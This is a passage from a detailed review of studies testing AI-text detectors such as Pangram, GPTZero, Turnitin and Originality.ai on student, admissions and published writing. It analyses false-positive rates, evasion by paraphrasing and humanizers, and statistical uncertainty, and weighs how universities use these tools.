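Average accuracy on the human controls was 67%, but the rate of false accusation was much lower than 33%. The ten controls and seven detectors gave 70 results. The published percentages imply that 44 of them were fully correct and five partly correct. Nine were false accusations, with a score of 60% AI or more. The other 12 were neither correct nor false accusations, but under this scoring they still lowered the detectors' accuracy.

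Copyleaks made five of the nine false accusations, Crossplag three and GPTZero one. The other four detectors made none.

The researchers put the average rate of false accusation at 15%, but that figure covers only six of the seven detectors. It leaves out GPTKit, which appears in the same table with no false accusations. Including GPTKit makes the rate nine out of 70, or 12.9%, instead of nine out of 60. It also raises the share of AI texts that went undetected from 65.7% to 68.4%. Both versions of the abstract refer to six detectors, although the tables list seven and the accuracy averages cover all seven. Perhaps the team added GPTKit late and did not update every figure.

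Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often these products wrongly flagged honest students' work, because ten texts are far too few. Five flags out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 80%, and a detector that wrongly flags one text in ten would still clear all ten controls about a third of the time. Running the same ten texts through seven detectors doesn't help much, because an oddly written text may mislead several of them at once. Although the paper is about inclusion, the researchers did not report results separately for the staff and the Vietnamese students, so the study adds nothing to the evidence on second-language writers.

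### Comparison with the earlier test of 14 tools

Weber-Wulff and colleagues ran most of their tests in March 2023, then tested Turnitin in April and PlagiarismCheck in May. Nine people each contributed six documents, and the resulting 54 documents were used in 756 tests. Each person wrote one text in English and one in another language, which they machine-translated. They generated the other four with ChatGPT, then left two unchanged, edited one by hand and ran one through an automated paraphrasing tool.

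Averaged over the 14 tools, accuracy was:

| Kind of document | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human, written in English | 96% |
| ChatGPT, unaltered | 74% |
| ChatGPT, edited by hand | 42% |
| ChatGPT, machine-paraphrased | 26% |

The result for hand editing fills a gap in the later study. The contributors replaced words with synonyms and reordered parts of sentences. Some changed only a few words, while others rewrote quite heavily. The researchers thought this was the most common form of cheating with AI. About half of the detectors' results on these texts were outright misses.

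Perkins and colleagues describe the effect of paraphrasing in the two studies as similar, but they compare different quantities. The 26% from the earlier study is the accuracy that remained after paraphrasing, while the 21% from their own study is the drop in accuracy. Paraphrasing lowered the tools' accuracy by 48 percentage points in the spring study and by 21 in the autumn one. The drops are closer as proportions of the starting accuracy, at about two thirds and a little over half.

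The two studies differ more on unaltered text. Both tested Turnitin, GPTZero, ZeroGPT, Crossplag and OpenAI's GPT-2 classifier. In the spring, these five gave 90 verdicts on plain ChatGPT text and missed seven times, with no misses by Turnitin. In the autumn, they averaged about 39% accuracy on plain AI text. It is unlikely that all five got so much worse in half a year. The spring study used only the February 2023 version of ChatGPT, while the autumn study used three other chatbots. The detectors still scored 76.9% on Bard's texts, close to the 74% from the spring, but GPT-4 and Claude 2 brought the average down.

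*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) supports this reading. It tested nine detectors on two collections of text and found that the choice of AI model and the length of the text affected detectors more than any deliberate alteration did. A fall in accuracy after rewording therefore means little unless you know which model wrote the text and how well the detector detected that model's text before the rewording.

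The two studies also differ on human writing, which detectors classified correctly 96% of the time in the spring study but 67% in the autumn one, partly because only the autumn study tested Copyleaks. In the spring study, machine translation raised the false positive rate on human texts from 2.4% to 11.1% across the 14 tools. GPTZero produced all three false positives on texts written in English and the most on translated texts. Altogether, it wrongly flagged nine of the 18 human documents, each time with the ambiguous result that the text may include parts written by AI. The autumn study would not have counted that result as a false positive, so the rate depends partly on which results researchers count as positive.

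Content at Scale, another of the 14 tools, did not label any document as AI-written. It classified all 18 human texts correctly and all 36 ChatGPT texts incorrectly.

### How much weight the test can bear

The later study has one clear advantage, which is that Perkins and colleagues altered the same 15 texts they had already tested, so they could compare each text with its original version. In the earlier study, contributors edited and paraphrased new ChatGPT texts, so some of the difference between categories may come from the texts themselves. The companies behind Turnitin and PlagiarismCheck also knew that the earlier study's documents were part of a test, and some tools gave different results when the researchers resubmitted the same document.

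The test used only 15 texts, and only three were university essays. The researchers applied one change at a time, but a student trying to avoid detection might combine several and then edit by hand. The researchers expected detectors to do even worse on such writing, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

Perkins and colleagues also altered only the AI texts, not their ten controls, so their study cannot show whether a detector would flag an essay that a student wrote and then paraphrased with software. Detectors in the earlier study wrongly flagged machine-translated texts, which suggests that some would. *Attacking Only Half the Data* criticises the common practice of altering only the AI texts, and reports that in the worst case a detector misclassified every altered human text.

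The test's other limitation is its age. The researchers called their results a snapshot that might not stay accurate for long, and all three chatbots are now several generations old. The best commercial detectors of 2026 do far better on unaltered text. Perkins, Vu and Khuat (2024) made the test texts public in *Data files*, so anyone could run them through current products. But a company could have trained its detector on these texts, as with the Stanford essays.

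### The researchers' advice to universities

Perkins and colleagues concluded that they could not recommend detectors for deciding whether a student had broken academic integrity rules, because the detectors had low accuracy, were easy to evade and could lead to false accusations. They saw a possible role for detectors in teaching, to start conversations with students about how AI text fits into their own writing, provided that no punishment could follow.

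Weber-Wulff and colleagues were stricter, concluding that the systems they tested should not be used in academic settings and that universities should focus on prevention and better assessment. They accepted that a detector's report might hint at misconduct, but said it could not be the only basis for a case. Their main objection, that a detector gives students nothing they could check or rebut, applies whatever the error rate.

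For the detectors of 2023, the advice against using scores to punish students is well supported, even with so few human controls. Nearly all the products missed most reworded AI text, and Copyleaks, which caught the most, also flagged five of the ten people who wrote their own text. The suggestion that detectors can help with teaching has much less support. Neither team tried them in a classroom, and a teacher who started such a conversation whenever Copyleaks flagged a text would have had it with those five people too.

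## Commercial detectors on plain and style-matched AI text, 2025 and 2026

The 2023 tests gave commercial detectors a poor reputation, but two later tests by researchers outside the detector companies showed that the best products had improved a lot. In both, Pangram and GPTZero caught nearly everything that a chatbot wrote from a simple request, and they rarely or never flagged human writing. In the second test, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the texts in which a chatbot imitated a particular author's style, and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones.

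### The Chicago test of 2025

For the first test, Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human texts from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Four chatbots (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) then each wrote a counterpart to every text, on the same topic and at a similar length, for a total of 7,968 AI texts.

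The two University of Chicago researchers ran all their texts through Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and OpenAI's free, open-source RoBERTa detector. The RoBERTa detector is an old classifier built to detect GPT-2 text, and it was also in the Stanford test and the 2023 test of rewording.

They first applied the same threshold to every detector, 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Pangram flagged none of the human texts, Originality.ai about 0.1% and GPTZero 0.7%. Averaged over the four chatbots, GPTZero missed 1.4% of the AI texts, Pangram 1.9% and Originality.ai 19%. Originality.ai's miss rate ranged from 3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 37% for Claude Opus 4. The free detector flagged 95% of the human texts.

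Jabarian and Imas also set a separate threshold for each detector in each genre, choosing the one that maximized the detector's detection rate minus its FPR. The table shows the results, with misses averaged over the four chatbots.

| Genre | Average words (human texts) | GPTZero, FPR / FNR | Originality.ai, FPR / FNR | Pangram, FPR / FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | 967 | 0.5% / 1.0% | 0.3% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% |
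| Résumés | 790 | 0% / 0% | 0.1% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| News | 460 | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0.3% / 0.4% | 0.1% / 0.2% |
| Blogs | 199 | 0.5% / 2.4% | 0% / 0.7% | 0% / 0.4% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 1.0% / 4.0% | 2.2% / 3.3% | 0.8% / 0.8% |
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 2.4% / 3.3% | 1.7% / 1.0% | 0.5% / 0.4% |

These rates are close to a best case, because tuning a threshold this way requires already knowing who wrote each text. Pangram's best threshold was about 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, and no school would switch between the two. Chicago Booth's summary, *Do AI Detectors Work Well Enough to Trust?*, reports an FPR below 1% for all three commercial products, which is true at the shared thresholds but not for every genre in the table.

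All three products had their highest error rates on the short reviews. About 8% of the texts in the collection had fewer than 50 words, and Originality.ai gave no score for some of these. The published rates imply that Pangram missed about 2% of the AI texts this short and GPTZero about 9%. Some of the higher error rates come from very few texts. For example, GPTZero missed 44% of the very short news items by Claude Opus 4, but that seems to be four out of nine.

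### How hard the texts were

Some of the collection was easier to classify than it sounds. The human novels were old ones from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and some of the excerpts had no full stops. A standard readability formula, which depends on sentence length, therefore put the human excerpts at a school grade of 45 on average and the AI versions at 8 to 10. A detector could do well on that half of the collection and still do poorly on other text. One of the short AI texts printed in the paper is a chatbot's refusal to write a joke, which is easy to recognize as AI. Neither problem explains the good results on news and blogs, though.

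All the human texts came from public datasets, so a company could have trained its detector on them. To check for signs of this in Pangram, the blogger veryfineprint bought 45 old books with no digital edition, scanned them and ran the text through the detector in 8,029 segments, as described in *Scanning for Pangram errors*. Pangram labelled one segment AI and three AI-assisted. All four contained tables that the blogger's AI text-recognition software had invented on blank pages. Memorised training data is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for Pangram's low false positive rate, at least on books.

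Even with thresholds chosen to suit it, the free detector flagged between 31% and 78% of the human texts, depending on the genre. For résumés by three of the four chatbots, its AUROC was below 0.5, meaning it tended to give the human résumés higher AI scores. Given these results, a general claim about the accuracy of "AI detectors" is of very little use unless it names the product.

### One humanizer

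Jabarian and Imas then put every AI text through StealthGPT, a humanizer (software sold to rewrite AI text so that detectors classify it as human). GPTZero had missed about 1% of the original texts. The published rates, weighted by the number of texts in each genre, imply that it missed about 56% of the rewritten ones. Originality.ai missed about 5% of the rewritten texts, and Pangram missed just under 1%. Pangram's worst result was on Amazon reviews written by Gemini 2.0 Flash, where it missed 5%.

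A reader might have caught some of the rewrites without a detector. One, a rewrite of a news story about a vote in the North Dakota state senate, blamed the outcome on "a recent court loss" that appears nowhere in the original. Another had a note about word choice in the middle of a sentence.

The result applies only to one humanizer and to detectors as they were in mid-2025. Pangram resisted that humanizer, but in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero each missed more than 96% of the humanized abstracts.

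### Policy caps

Since scores from different products are not comparable, Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution first set the highest FPR it will tolerate, which they call a policy cap. The institution then adjusts each detector's threshold until the FPR on known human texts is within the cap, and compares how much AI text each detector misses.

Suppose that a university sets the cap at 0.5%, which allows about ten false flags on the 1,992 human texts. On the 1,992 texts by Claude Opus 4, the hardest of the four chatbots for most of the detectors, the comparison works out as follows:

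- Pangram reaches the cap with ten false flags and misses 0.35% of the AI texts, or seven.
- Originality.ai comes out slightly over the cap, at 0.55%, and misses 23%, or about 460.
- GPTZero misses all 1,992.

GPTZero's result looks like a mistake but follows from how it scores. It gives most texts a score very close to 0 or 1, and it had given about 14 human texts a score above 0.9. Its FPR was 0.71% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. The only way to bring it under 0.5% was to raise the threshold so far that GPTZero flagged nothing at all. With a cap of 1%, the 14 false flags are acceptable and GPTZero becomes a good detector again, as the average misses over the four chatbots show:

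| Cap on the FPR | GPTZero misses | Originality.ai misses | Pangram misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100% | 29.9% | 1.5% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 10.2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 1.4% | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 1.4% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |

Pangram ranks first under every cap, but the detector in second place changes twice. The top row deserves little weight because the collection is too small to test a cap of 0.01%. A single false flag among its 1,992 texts is already an FPR of 0.05%.

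An institution has no reason to allow as many false flags as a cap permits. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged no human texts and missed about 43 texts by Claude Opus 4. Loosening the threshold to the 0.5% cap on false flags catches 36 more AI texts but wrongly flags ten human ones. A website removing fake reviews might accept that tradeoff, but a misconduct office should not. Even a 0.5% cap is generous for a university, since it would permit 250 false flags on 50,000 honest essays.

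Jabarian and Imas recommend a strict cap in education, partly because they expect it to let students correct their grammar with AI without being flagged. They did not include any lightly edited texts, so this expectation is a guess. The method itself seems sound, as long as the institution sets the thresholds using writing like its own students', such as essays from before ChatGPT.

### Epoch AI's test of June 2026

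Lee (2026) ran the second test for Epoch AI, with newer chatbots and newer versions of the same three commercial detectors. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words, all from before 2022. They came from 99 well-known writers, five passages each, with equal numbers of bloggers, fiction writers and scientists.

Three chatbots, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then wrote two passages for each author. For one, the chatbot received several of the author's real passages and wrote a new one in the same style. For the other, it received only a short request for a piece on the same topic. This gave 297 passages of each kind, matched by topic and chatbot. Lee removed titles and headings so that the detectors assessed only the prose, and used each product's default verdict, as an ordinary customer would.

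| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 (4%) |
| Plain AI passages missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 (1%) | 1 of 297 (under 1%) |
| Style imitations missed | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |
| Imitations missed, fiction | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Imitations missed, blogs | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Imitations missed, science | 25% | 24% | 29% |

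Epoch AI's summary of the test gives a miss rate of "roughly one in five", which is close to Originality.ai's rate but about double that of the other two detectors.

Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false flags were on fiction, where it wrongly flagged one passage in ten. In the Chicago test, at the shared threshold of 0.5, it flagged almost no human texts but missed many plain AI ones. In Epoch AI's test, it flagged more human texts and missed almost no plain AI ones. A looser threshold would produce this change, although the product's version and the texts also differed.

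### Style imitation and scientific writing

Imitation made AI-written science much harder to detect but had little effect on the detection of fiction. Without imitation, each detector missed at most one of the 99 AI science passages. Imitation may work better in science because scientific writing follows such strict conventions that a chatbot with a few examples can copy most of what makes it look human, while a short story leaves more room for the chatbot's own habits to show. Epoch AI did not test this explanation.

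Pangram's accuracy also varied by chatbot. It missed 16 of the 33 scientific imitations by Gemini 3.1 Pro (48%) but only four of the 33 by Claude Opus 4.8. With so few passages, the Gemini figure could easily be 35% or 60% in a larger test.

The chatbots might have imitated the 99 well-known authors unusually well because their writing was already in the training data, but results for less famous people suggest that this is not the whole explanation. In *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), GPTZero classified fewer than 55% of imitations of everyday writers as human for every combination of model and dataset, and often fewer than 20%. It passed almost none of GPT-4o's imitations but many more of Gemini 2.0 Flash's, especially of work emails and news reports. The study used an older GPTZero and older chatbots, so its rates are not comparable with Epoch AI's, but a detector that passes even 20% of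 imitations has the same problem.

AI-written mathematics is even harder for at least one detector to identify, even when it doesn't imitate a particular style. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports that Pangram 4, a later version than the one Epoch AI used, detected only 32.4% of AI-written mathematical proofs, counting "Mixed" verdicts as detections. A clean Pangram result is therefore very weak evidence that a student wrote a proof without AI.

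### What zero false flags out of 495 can prove

Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on the human passages, but this doesn't show that their FPR is zero. If a detector wrongly flags a share p of such passages, and each passage is an independent trial, the chance that it clears all 495 is

(1 − p)^495

For a p of 1%, the chance is about 0.7%, so a rate that high is hard to reconcile with the result. For a p of 0.1%, the chance is 61%, so a clean result would be no surprise. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time:

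(1 − p)^495 = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/495) ≈ 0.6%

The true FPR could therefore be as high as about 0.6% at 95% confidence. (A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of texts.)

The test is therefore good evidence that the error rates of 2023 no longer hold, but it cannot confirm the companies' current claims. GPTZero would have to classify about 10,000 human texts without an error to support its stated rate of 0.03%, and Pangram would have to classify about 73,000 to support its rate of 0.0041%.

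Even 0.6% may be too low, because the passages were not fully independent. If a detector's mistakes depend mainly on a writer's style, five passages by one person provide little more evidence than one. In the extreme case, the sample is effectively 99 authors, and the limit rises to about 3% of authors.

Larger samples put tighter limits on Pangram's false positive rate, though for other kinds of writing. According to *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Pangram falsely flagged one of 5,000 scientific abstracts, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.11%. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 control web pages, or about 0.01%. It also cleared all 1,593 pages in that sample that the openly available Pangram model had flagged, so those flags were probably errors rather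 than early machine text.

In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist Freddie deBoer (2026) describes being accused of using AI after Pangram judged a section of about 300 words to be entirely AI-written, with high confidence. When deBoer submitted the whole essay of about 5,000 words, including that section, Pangram judged all of it human, also with high confidence. Pangram also judged smaller pieces of the section to be human. Only deBoer knows for certain who wrote the essay, but the contradictory verdicts are a problem either way. If an accuser tests several extracts and reports only the worst result, the FPR that the company advertises no longer applies.

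### How much depends on "Mixed" verdicts

Epoch AI's figures for the imitations count every "Mixed" verdict as a miss. If those verdicts count as detections, Pangram's miss rate falls from 10.1% to 6.1% and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%. Originality.ai has no "Mixed" verdict, so its miss rate stays at 18%.

In this test, counting "Mixed" verdicts as "AI" would have added no false positives, because neither detector returned "Mixed" for any human passage. It would have added many on the admissions essays that Isley and colleagues studied. In the three application cycles before ChatGPT could have had much effect, Pangram wrongly labeled 0.0% to 0.1% of essays "AI" each year. Counting "Mixed" as well raised the rate to between 1.4% and 2.8%. GPTZero's rate rose from at most 0.3%, counting only high-confidence "AI" verdicts, to between 1.0% and 1.6%, counting every "AI" or "Mixed" verdict.

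A "Mixed" verdict is therefore much weaker evidence than an "AI" verdict from the same product. This is awkward for universities because students who use AI often write part of the text themselves.

### Why coursework is a separate question

Neither test included student essays. The human texts were novels, news, reviews, résumés, blogs, published fiction and scientific papers, and in Epoch AI's test all the writers were well known. First-year students write differently, often in a second language and in answer to a set question that leads the whole class to make the same points. Every text was meant to be either fully human or fully AI, so the tests didn't cover chatbot drafts edited by hand. Neither test included Turnitin, so a university that relies on it can't assume Pangram's results apply.

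The results also apply only to the versions tested. When Pangram released version 3.3, it acknowledged that its detector had labeled some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human in the preceding weeks. Epoch AI tested version 3.3.2, after the correction. An earlier test might have found more misses on plain AI text, and misses could increase again whenever a new chatbot appears.

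The admissions essays are closer to coursework than anything in the two tests, and they were private, so the companies are unlikely to have trained on them. They also show how errors add up when one person submits several pieces. Each applicant wrote at least five essays, far fewer than the number of assignments a student submits at a university that checks every one. Each year, Pangram wrongly labeled at least one essay "AI" for 0.2% to 0.5% of applicants, several times its error rate per essay. With "Mixed" verdicts included, the share was between 6.3% and 11.9%.

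## Tests on student coursework: short answers, mixed authorship and second-language essays

In 2026 tests on student writing, detectors mostly appear less accurate than in tests on books, news and blogs. In one of the student tests, Turnitin and Originality.ai misclassified more than 30% of the texts, but most of those errors seem to have been on AI text or on essays that combined human and AI writing. Pangram and GPTZero rarely labeled real admissions essays from before ChatGPT as AI.

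### Turnitin and Originality.ai on 192 texts

Hadra, Cambridge and Mesbah (2026, *International Journal for Educational Integrity*) ran both detectors on a balanced set of 192 texts. The set contained student essays in English as a foreign language, texts by professional writers, AI texts, and hybrids of human and AI writing.

The researchers used each detector's AI percentage to sort the texts into three categories (human, hybrid or AI) and counted a result as correct only if the category was right. This is stricter than the tests on web text, because a middling score for a fully AI-written essay counts as an error even though an instructor would still see a flag.

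| | Turnitin | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|
| All texts in the right category | 61% | 69% |
| Average of the rates for the three categories | 51% | 60% |
| Hybrids in the right category | 31% | 2% |
| Human texts in the right category (calculated) | about 91% | about 96% |
| AI texts in the right category (calculated) | about 31% | about 82% |

The last two rows follow from the others if the set had 48 texts of each of the four kinds. For Turnitin, the three rates must add up to 3 × 0.51, or 1.53. Subtracting 0.31 for the hybrids leaves h + a = 1.22, where h is the rate for human texts and a the rate for AI texts. Human texts make up half the set and the other two categories a quarter each, so

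0.5h + 0.25a + 0.25 × 0.31 = 0.61

which gives h ≈ 0.91 and a ≈ 0.31. Rounding in the published figures could shift these results by a few points.

By this calculation, Turnitin classified only about 15 of the 48 AI texts correctly, but it may have scored many of the others as hybrids rather than as human. An earlier test suggests that it does better on plain AI text. *The Robustness of AI-Classifiers in the Face of AI-Assisted Plagiarism* (Ibrahim, Al Otaibi and Sibai, 2025) found that Turnitin's accuracy on AI texts was above average, but that it dropped slightly after paraphrasing and significantly after use of a humanizer.

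Both detectors did much better on humanities texts than on science texts. *The False Positive Epidemic*, an Arab World Books advocacy article against detectors, puts the gap at 28 to 38 percentage points and calls it a bias. If the calculation above is right, most of the gap must come from AI and hybrid texts on scientific subjects, because the two detectors misclassified only about nine and four of the 96 human texts, too few to produce it. The gap therefore doesn't mean that the detectors wrongly flagged human-written science texts that much more often.

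The evidence on second-language writers is just as limited. Originality.ai did somewhat better on the professional texts than on the student essays, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058) and probably rests on about four errors.

Hadra and colleagues concluded that neither detector is reliable enough to be the sole basis for a misconduct decision. The results on human-written texts alone support that conclusion, because even a 4% error rate would be far too high for a university that checks thousands of essays.

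### Why hybrids fail most

A detector must give a hybrid text a score in the middle to classify it correctly, and some detectors rarely do. Originality.ai has no "Mixed" verdict, and a classifier trained on examples labelled human or AI learns to choose between the two. That is probably why Originality.ai did well on human and AI texts but classified only one of the 48 hybrids correctly. Turnitin's score is a percentage of sentences, so it can more easily fall in the middle. It did so for about 15 of the hybrids, but there were so few hybrids in the test that the true rate could be anywhere from 20% to 45%.

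Mixed authorship also weakens the statistical signal. If a chatbot wrote every second sentence of an essay, the essay's average perplexity will fall between typical human and typical AI values, where the two kinds of text overlap most. A detector can avoid this by scoring each passage separately, but each score is then based on fewer words. Detectors should do best when the AI text forms one long block and worst when it is scattered through the essay.

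People also disagree about what a hybrid is. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* points out that some writers edit a chatbot's draft, while others have a chatbot improve their own, and a text may go back and forth several times. Oxford e-Research Centre's *The question of AI detection* gives the example of a student who dictates sophisticated ideas to an AI tool, which then helps with phrasing, grammar and structure. Much of that essay's wording is the AI's, but all of its content is the student's. A university's rules may depend on the content, while a detector can only assess the wording.

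Hao, a researcher at ETS, which runs the GRE admissions test, says that no generally applicable method can reliably identify mixed texts. Tests with a few fixed questions are a partial exception. Examiners can have chatbots write a large pool of answers to each question, perhaps 200, and look for substantial overlap with a candidate's answer. Hao and a colleague built a tool called GPTCollider to do this. The candidate can inspect a match by comparing the two passages, which isn't possible with a detector score. But the method is impractical for ordinary coursework, because there are too many questions and they change too often.

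### How far Turnitin's percentages can be off

Lucky Atamhenwan's study of 81 essays, which Times Higher Education reported in June 2026, examined mixed authorship in more detail, using AI text from ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini. Turnitin's scores tended to be too high for essays with a little AI text and too low for essays with a lot.

Part of this pattern may come from the scale. Turnitin shows no number between 1% and 19%, so if an essay is 18% AI-written, any number it does show is too high. The score for a fully AI-written essay can't be too high. But neither limit explains an overestimate at 35% or an underestimate at 75%.

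Another possible cause is that Atamhenwan measured the AI share by words, while Turnitin reports it by sentences. Suppose a chatbot wrote 400 words of a 1,000-word essay in 16 long sentences, and the student wrote the other 600 in 40 short ones. A perfect detector that counts sentences would report 16 out of 56, or 29%, although the chatbot wrote 40% of the words.

Josh Johnston, Turnitin's vice-president of AI, replied that the scores rose with the amount of AI writing. That is a fair reading of the results, and it supports using the score to decide which essays to look at first. It is weaker support for the accuracy of the percentage itself, which a university relies on if it sets a disciplinary threshold at, say, 30%. Johnston also said that detecting AI writing should start a conversation between teacher and student.

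Turnitin produced no false positives in this test, and every mixed essay in which it flagged AI words did contain some. But even if all 81 essays had been written by humans, finding no false positives could not have ruled out a false positive rate of 3.6%.

Atamhenwan, who also founded an AI company, suggested treating a score above 60% as one key indicator, to be weighed with the university's policies and how open the student has been. Low scores tended to exaggerate how much AI a student had used, which gives some support for a high cut-off. Sam Illingworth of Edinburgh Napier University was particularly worried about students with low scores, such as those who need a little help with structure.

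### Short assignments and technical subjects

In the largest of these studies, *Trusting AI to detect AI?* (*Computers and Education*, March 2026), Sun and colleagues tested 13 commercial and open-source detectors on more than 280,000 samples of student coursework, theses and engineering code. The detectors performed acceptably on long theses but failed systematically on short coursework and code. The researchers also reported a significant bias against science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), which they attributed to technical writing being formulaic. When they combined several kinds of editing, up to 88% of the AI text escaped detection.

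A 2026 gentic.news article about the study, *Study of 280,000 Samples Shows AI Detectors Fail on Short Coursework*, adds that the student work dated from before generative AI and that the researchers paired it with AI versions. That would be a sound design, but the article isn't a reliable source for details. It is AI-generated, and it gives 26% as the false positive rate of OpenAI's withdrawn classifier, when 26% was the share of AI text the classifier caught.

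The result for short coursework is the easiest to believe, because a short text gives a detector less evidence. Suppose that AI text averages 0.3 points lower than human text on some word-by-word score, and that the score varies between words with a standard deviation of 3. If the words varied independently, the random error in a text's average would be

3 ÷ √(number of words)

For a 400-word essay, the error is 0.15, half the gap between human and AI text. For a 100-word answer, it is 0.3, as large as the gap. If the errors are normally distributed, the AUROC falls from about 0.92 for the essay to about 0.76 for the answer. Real detectors use more than one score, but their error also grows as the text gets shorter. Hao also reports a sharp drop in performance on short responses, and Turnitin gives no score below 300 words.

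By contrast, Hadra and colleagues found that both detectors were less accurate on longer texts (p < 0.015 for Turnitin and p < 0.002 for Originality.ai). This may be because the study used three categories. A long AI essay has more passages that a detector could miss, and a few misses may be enough to move it from "AI" to "hybrid". This one result is not enough to conclude that short answers are safer to check.

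Code is even harder to classify. The rules of a programming language fix many of the symbols, and a standard exercise may have only a few sensible solutions, so an author's habits have less room to show. Mathematical proofs present a similar problem, and Pangram 4 missed most of the AI-written proofs in an earlier test.

The evidence on STEM prose is more mixed than the headlines suggest. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, a University of Notre Dame test of research abstracts, Pangram and GPTZero flagged recent non-STEM originals far more often than STEM ones, though some of those authors may have used AI. Originality.ai's *Eliminating False-Positives in STEM-Student Writing* gives results from an Arizona State University test on essays by STEM students:

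| Detector | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|
| Copyleaks | 0% | 6.2% |
| Originality.ai | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPTZero | 2.0% | 10.2% |
| DetectGPT | 18% | 42.8% |

Originality.ai chose to publicise a test in which it did well. Judging by the percentages, the test seems to have used only about 50 essays of each kind, so 2.0% is probably a single essay. DetectGPT, a free research method, had a false positive rate at least nine times that of any commercial product. When a study such as Sun and colleagues' reports on 13 commercial and open-source detectors together, the weakest ones may account for much of the apparent bias. A STEM department would need to know the false positive rate of its own detector on its own students' reports.

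### Essays from a model that the detector has not seen

Students can switch to a new chatbot on the day it comes out, while a detector may have been trained only on older ones. To test how much this matters, Hao used seven OpenAI models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1, o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-5. Each model wrote 200 essays of about 500 words on each of two public GRE questions. Hao added 200 human essays on the same questions.

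For each model, Hao trained a separate detector on 300 of its essays and 100 of the human ones. The detectors' only input was a set of perplexity measures from GPT-2, including the perplexity of the whole essay and how perplexity varied from sentence to sentence. Hao then tested every detector on 100 new essays from each model, mixed with the other 100 human essays.

Each detector did very well on essays from the model it was trained on. Detectors trained on any of the five older models also worked on essays from the other four, with AUROCs above 0.8 and often above 0.9, but they did poorly on essays from o4-mini and GPT-5. Detectors trained on either of those two worked fairly well on the other and poorly on the older five.

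A detector trained on essays from all seven models did very well on each of them, so Hao recommends training on as many models as possible. But the experiment tested the detector only on models it had trained on, so it doesn't show how well the detector would do on a new one. Detectors trained on GPT-4o struggled with GPT-5, and a university couldn't have predicted that from GPT-5's name or maker.

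The test covered one company's models, two questions and a fairly simple kind of detector. Commercial classifiers train on far more varied text, and their makers update them, so the drop for a new chatbot may be smaller. It can still happen, as it did when Pangram missed some text from new OpenAI and Anthropic models before version 3.3. A university that buys a detector therefore needs to know when the maker last updated it, as well as its published error rates.

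### False flags on real admissions essays

Isley and colleagues measured false positives on the essays from 2020 to 2022. The last of these were due one day after ChatGPT's release. The essays were 250 to 500 words long and answered set questions about motivation, background and public service. The table gives the lowest and highest yearly rates for GPTZero 3.9 and Pangram 3.1. An applicant counts as flagged if the detector flags at least one of their essays.

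| What counts as a flag | Essays wrongly flagged | Applicants wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, "AI" with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero, "AI" with any confidence | 0.3–0.4% | 1.3–1.8% |
| GPTZero, "AI" or "Mixed" with high confidence | 0.6–1.0% | 2.9–4.3% |
| GPTZero, "AI" or "Mixed" with any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram, "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram, "AI" or "Mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

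If a university counts only "AI" results, Pangram has the lowest rate in the table and is the safest detector here, but if "Mixed" results count as well, it has the highest rate and is the riskiest.

The false flags also seem to have been spread across many applicants rather than concentrated among a few with an unusual style. Pangram wrongly flagged 2.8% of the 2022 essays under the looser rule. If errors were independent across an applicant's five essays, about 13% of applicants would have at least one flag (1 − 0.972⁵), and 11.9% did. If errors were also independent in coursework, at a rate of 1.4% per essay, a student who submitted 40 honest essays would have a 43% chance of at least one false "AI" or "Mixed" verdict. At 0.1% per essay, the chance would be about 4%.

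Where AI use is common, "Mixed" verdicts can still help estimate how many applicants use AI, but they are wrong far too often to justify accusing any one applicant. Pangram labelled about 11% of the essays "Mixed" in 2025, compared with 1.4% to 2.7% before ChatGPT. If its error rate on human essays had not changed, at most about a quarter of the 2025 "Mixed" verdicts were false.

Isley and colleagues found no evidence that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants, or those who had taken the TOEFL or a similar test, more often than others. In the Stanford test, by contrast, detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of second-language essays. But the Isley study included only about 30 wrongly flagged applicants, so it could have missed a moderate difference, and people applying to a competitive American master's programme probably write better English than most learners. Hao, who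 co-wrote two 2024 studies of a large writing test, cites them as further evidence that carefully developed detectors need not be biased against non-native speakers.

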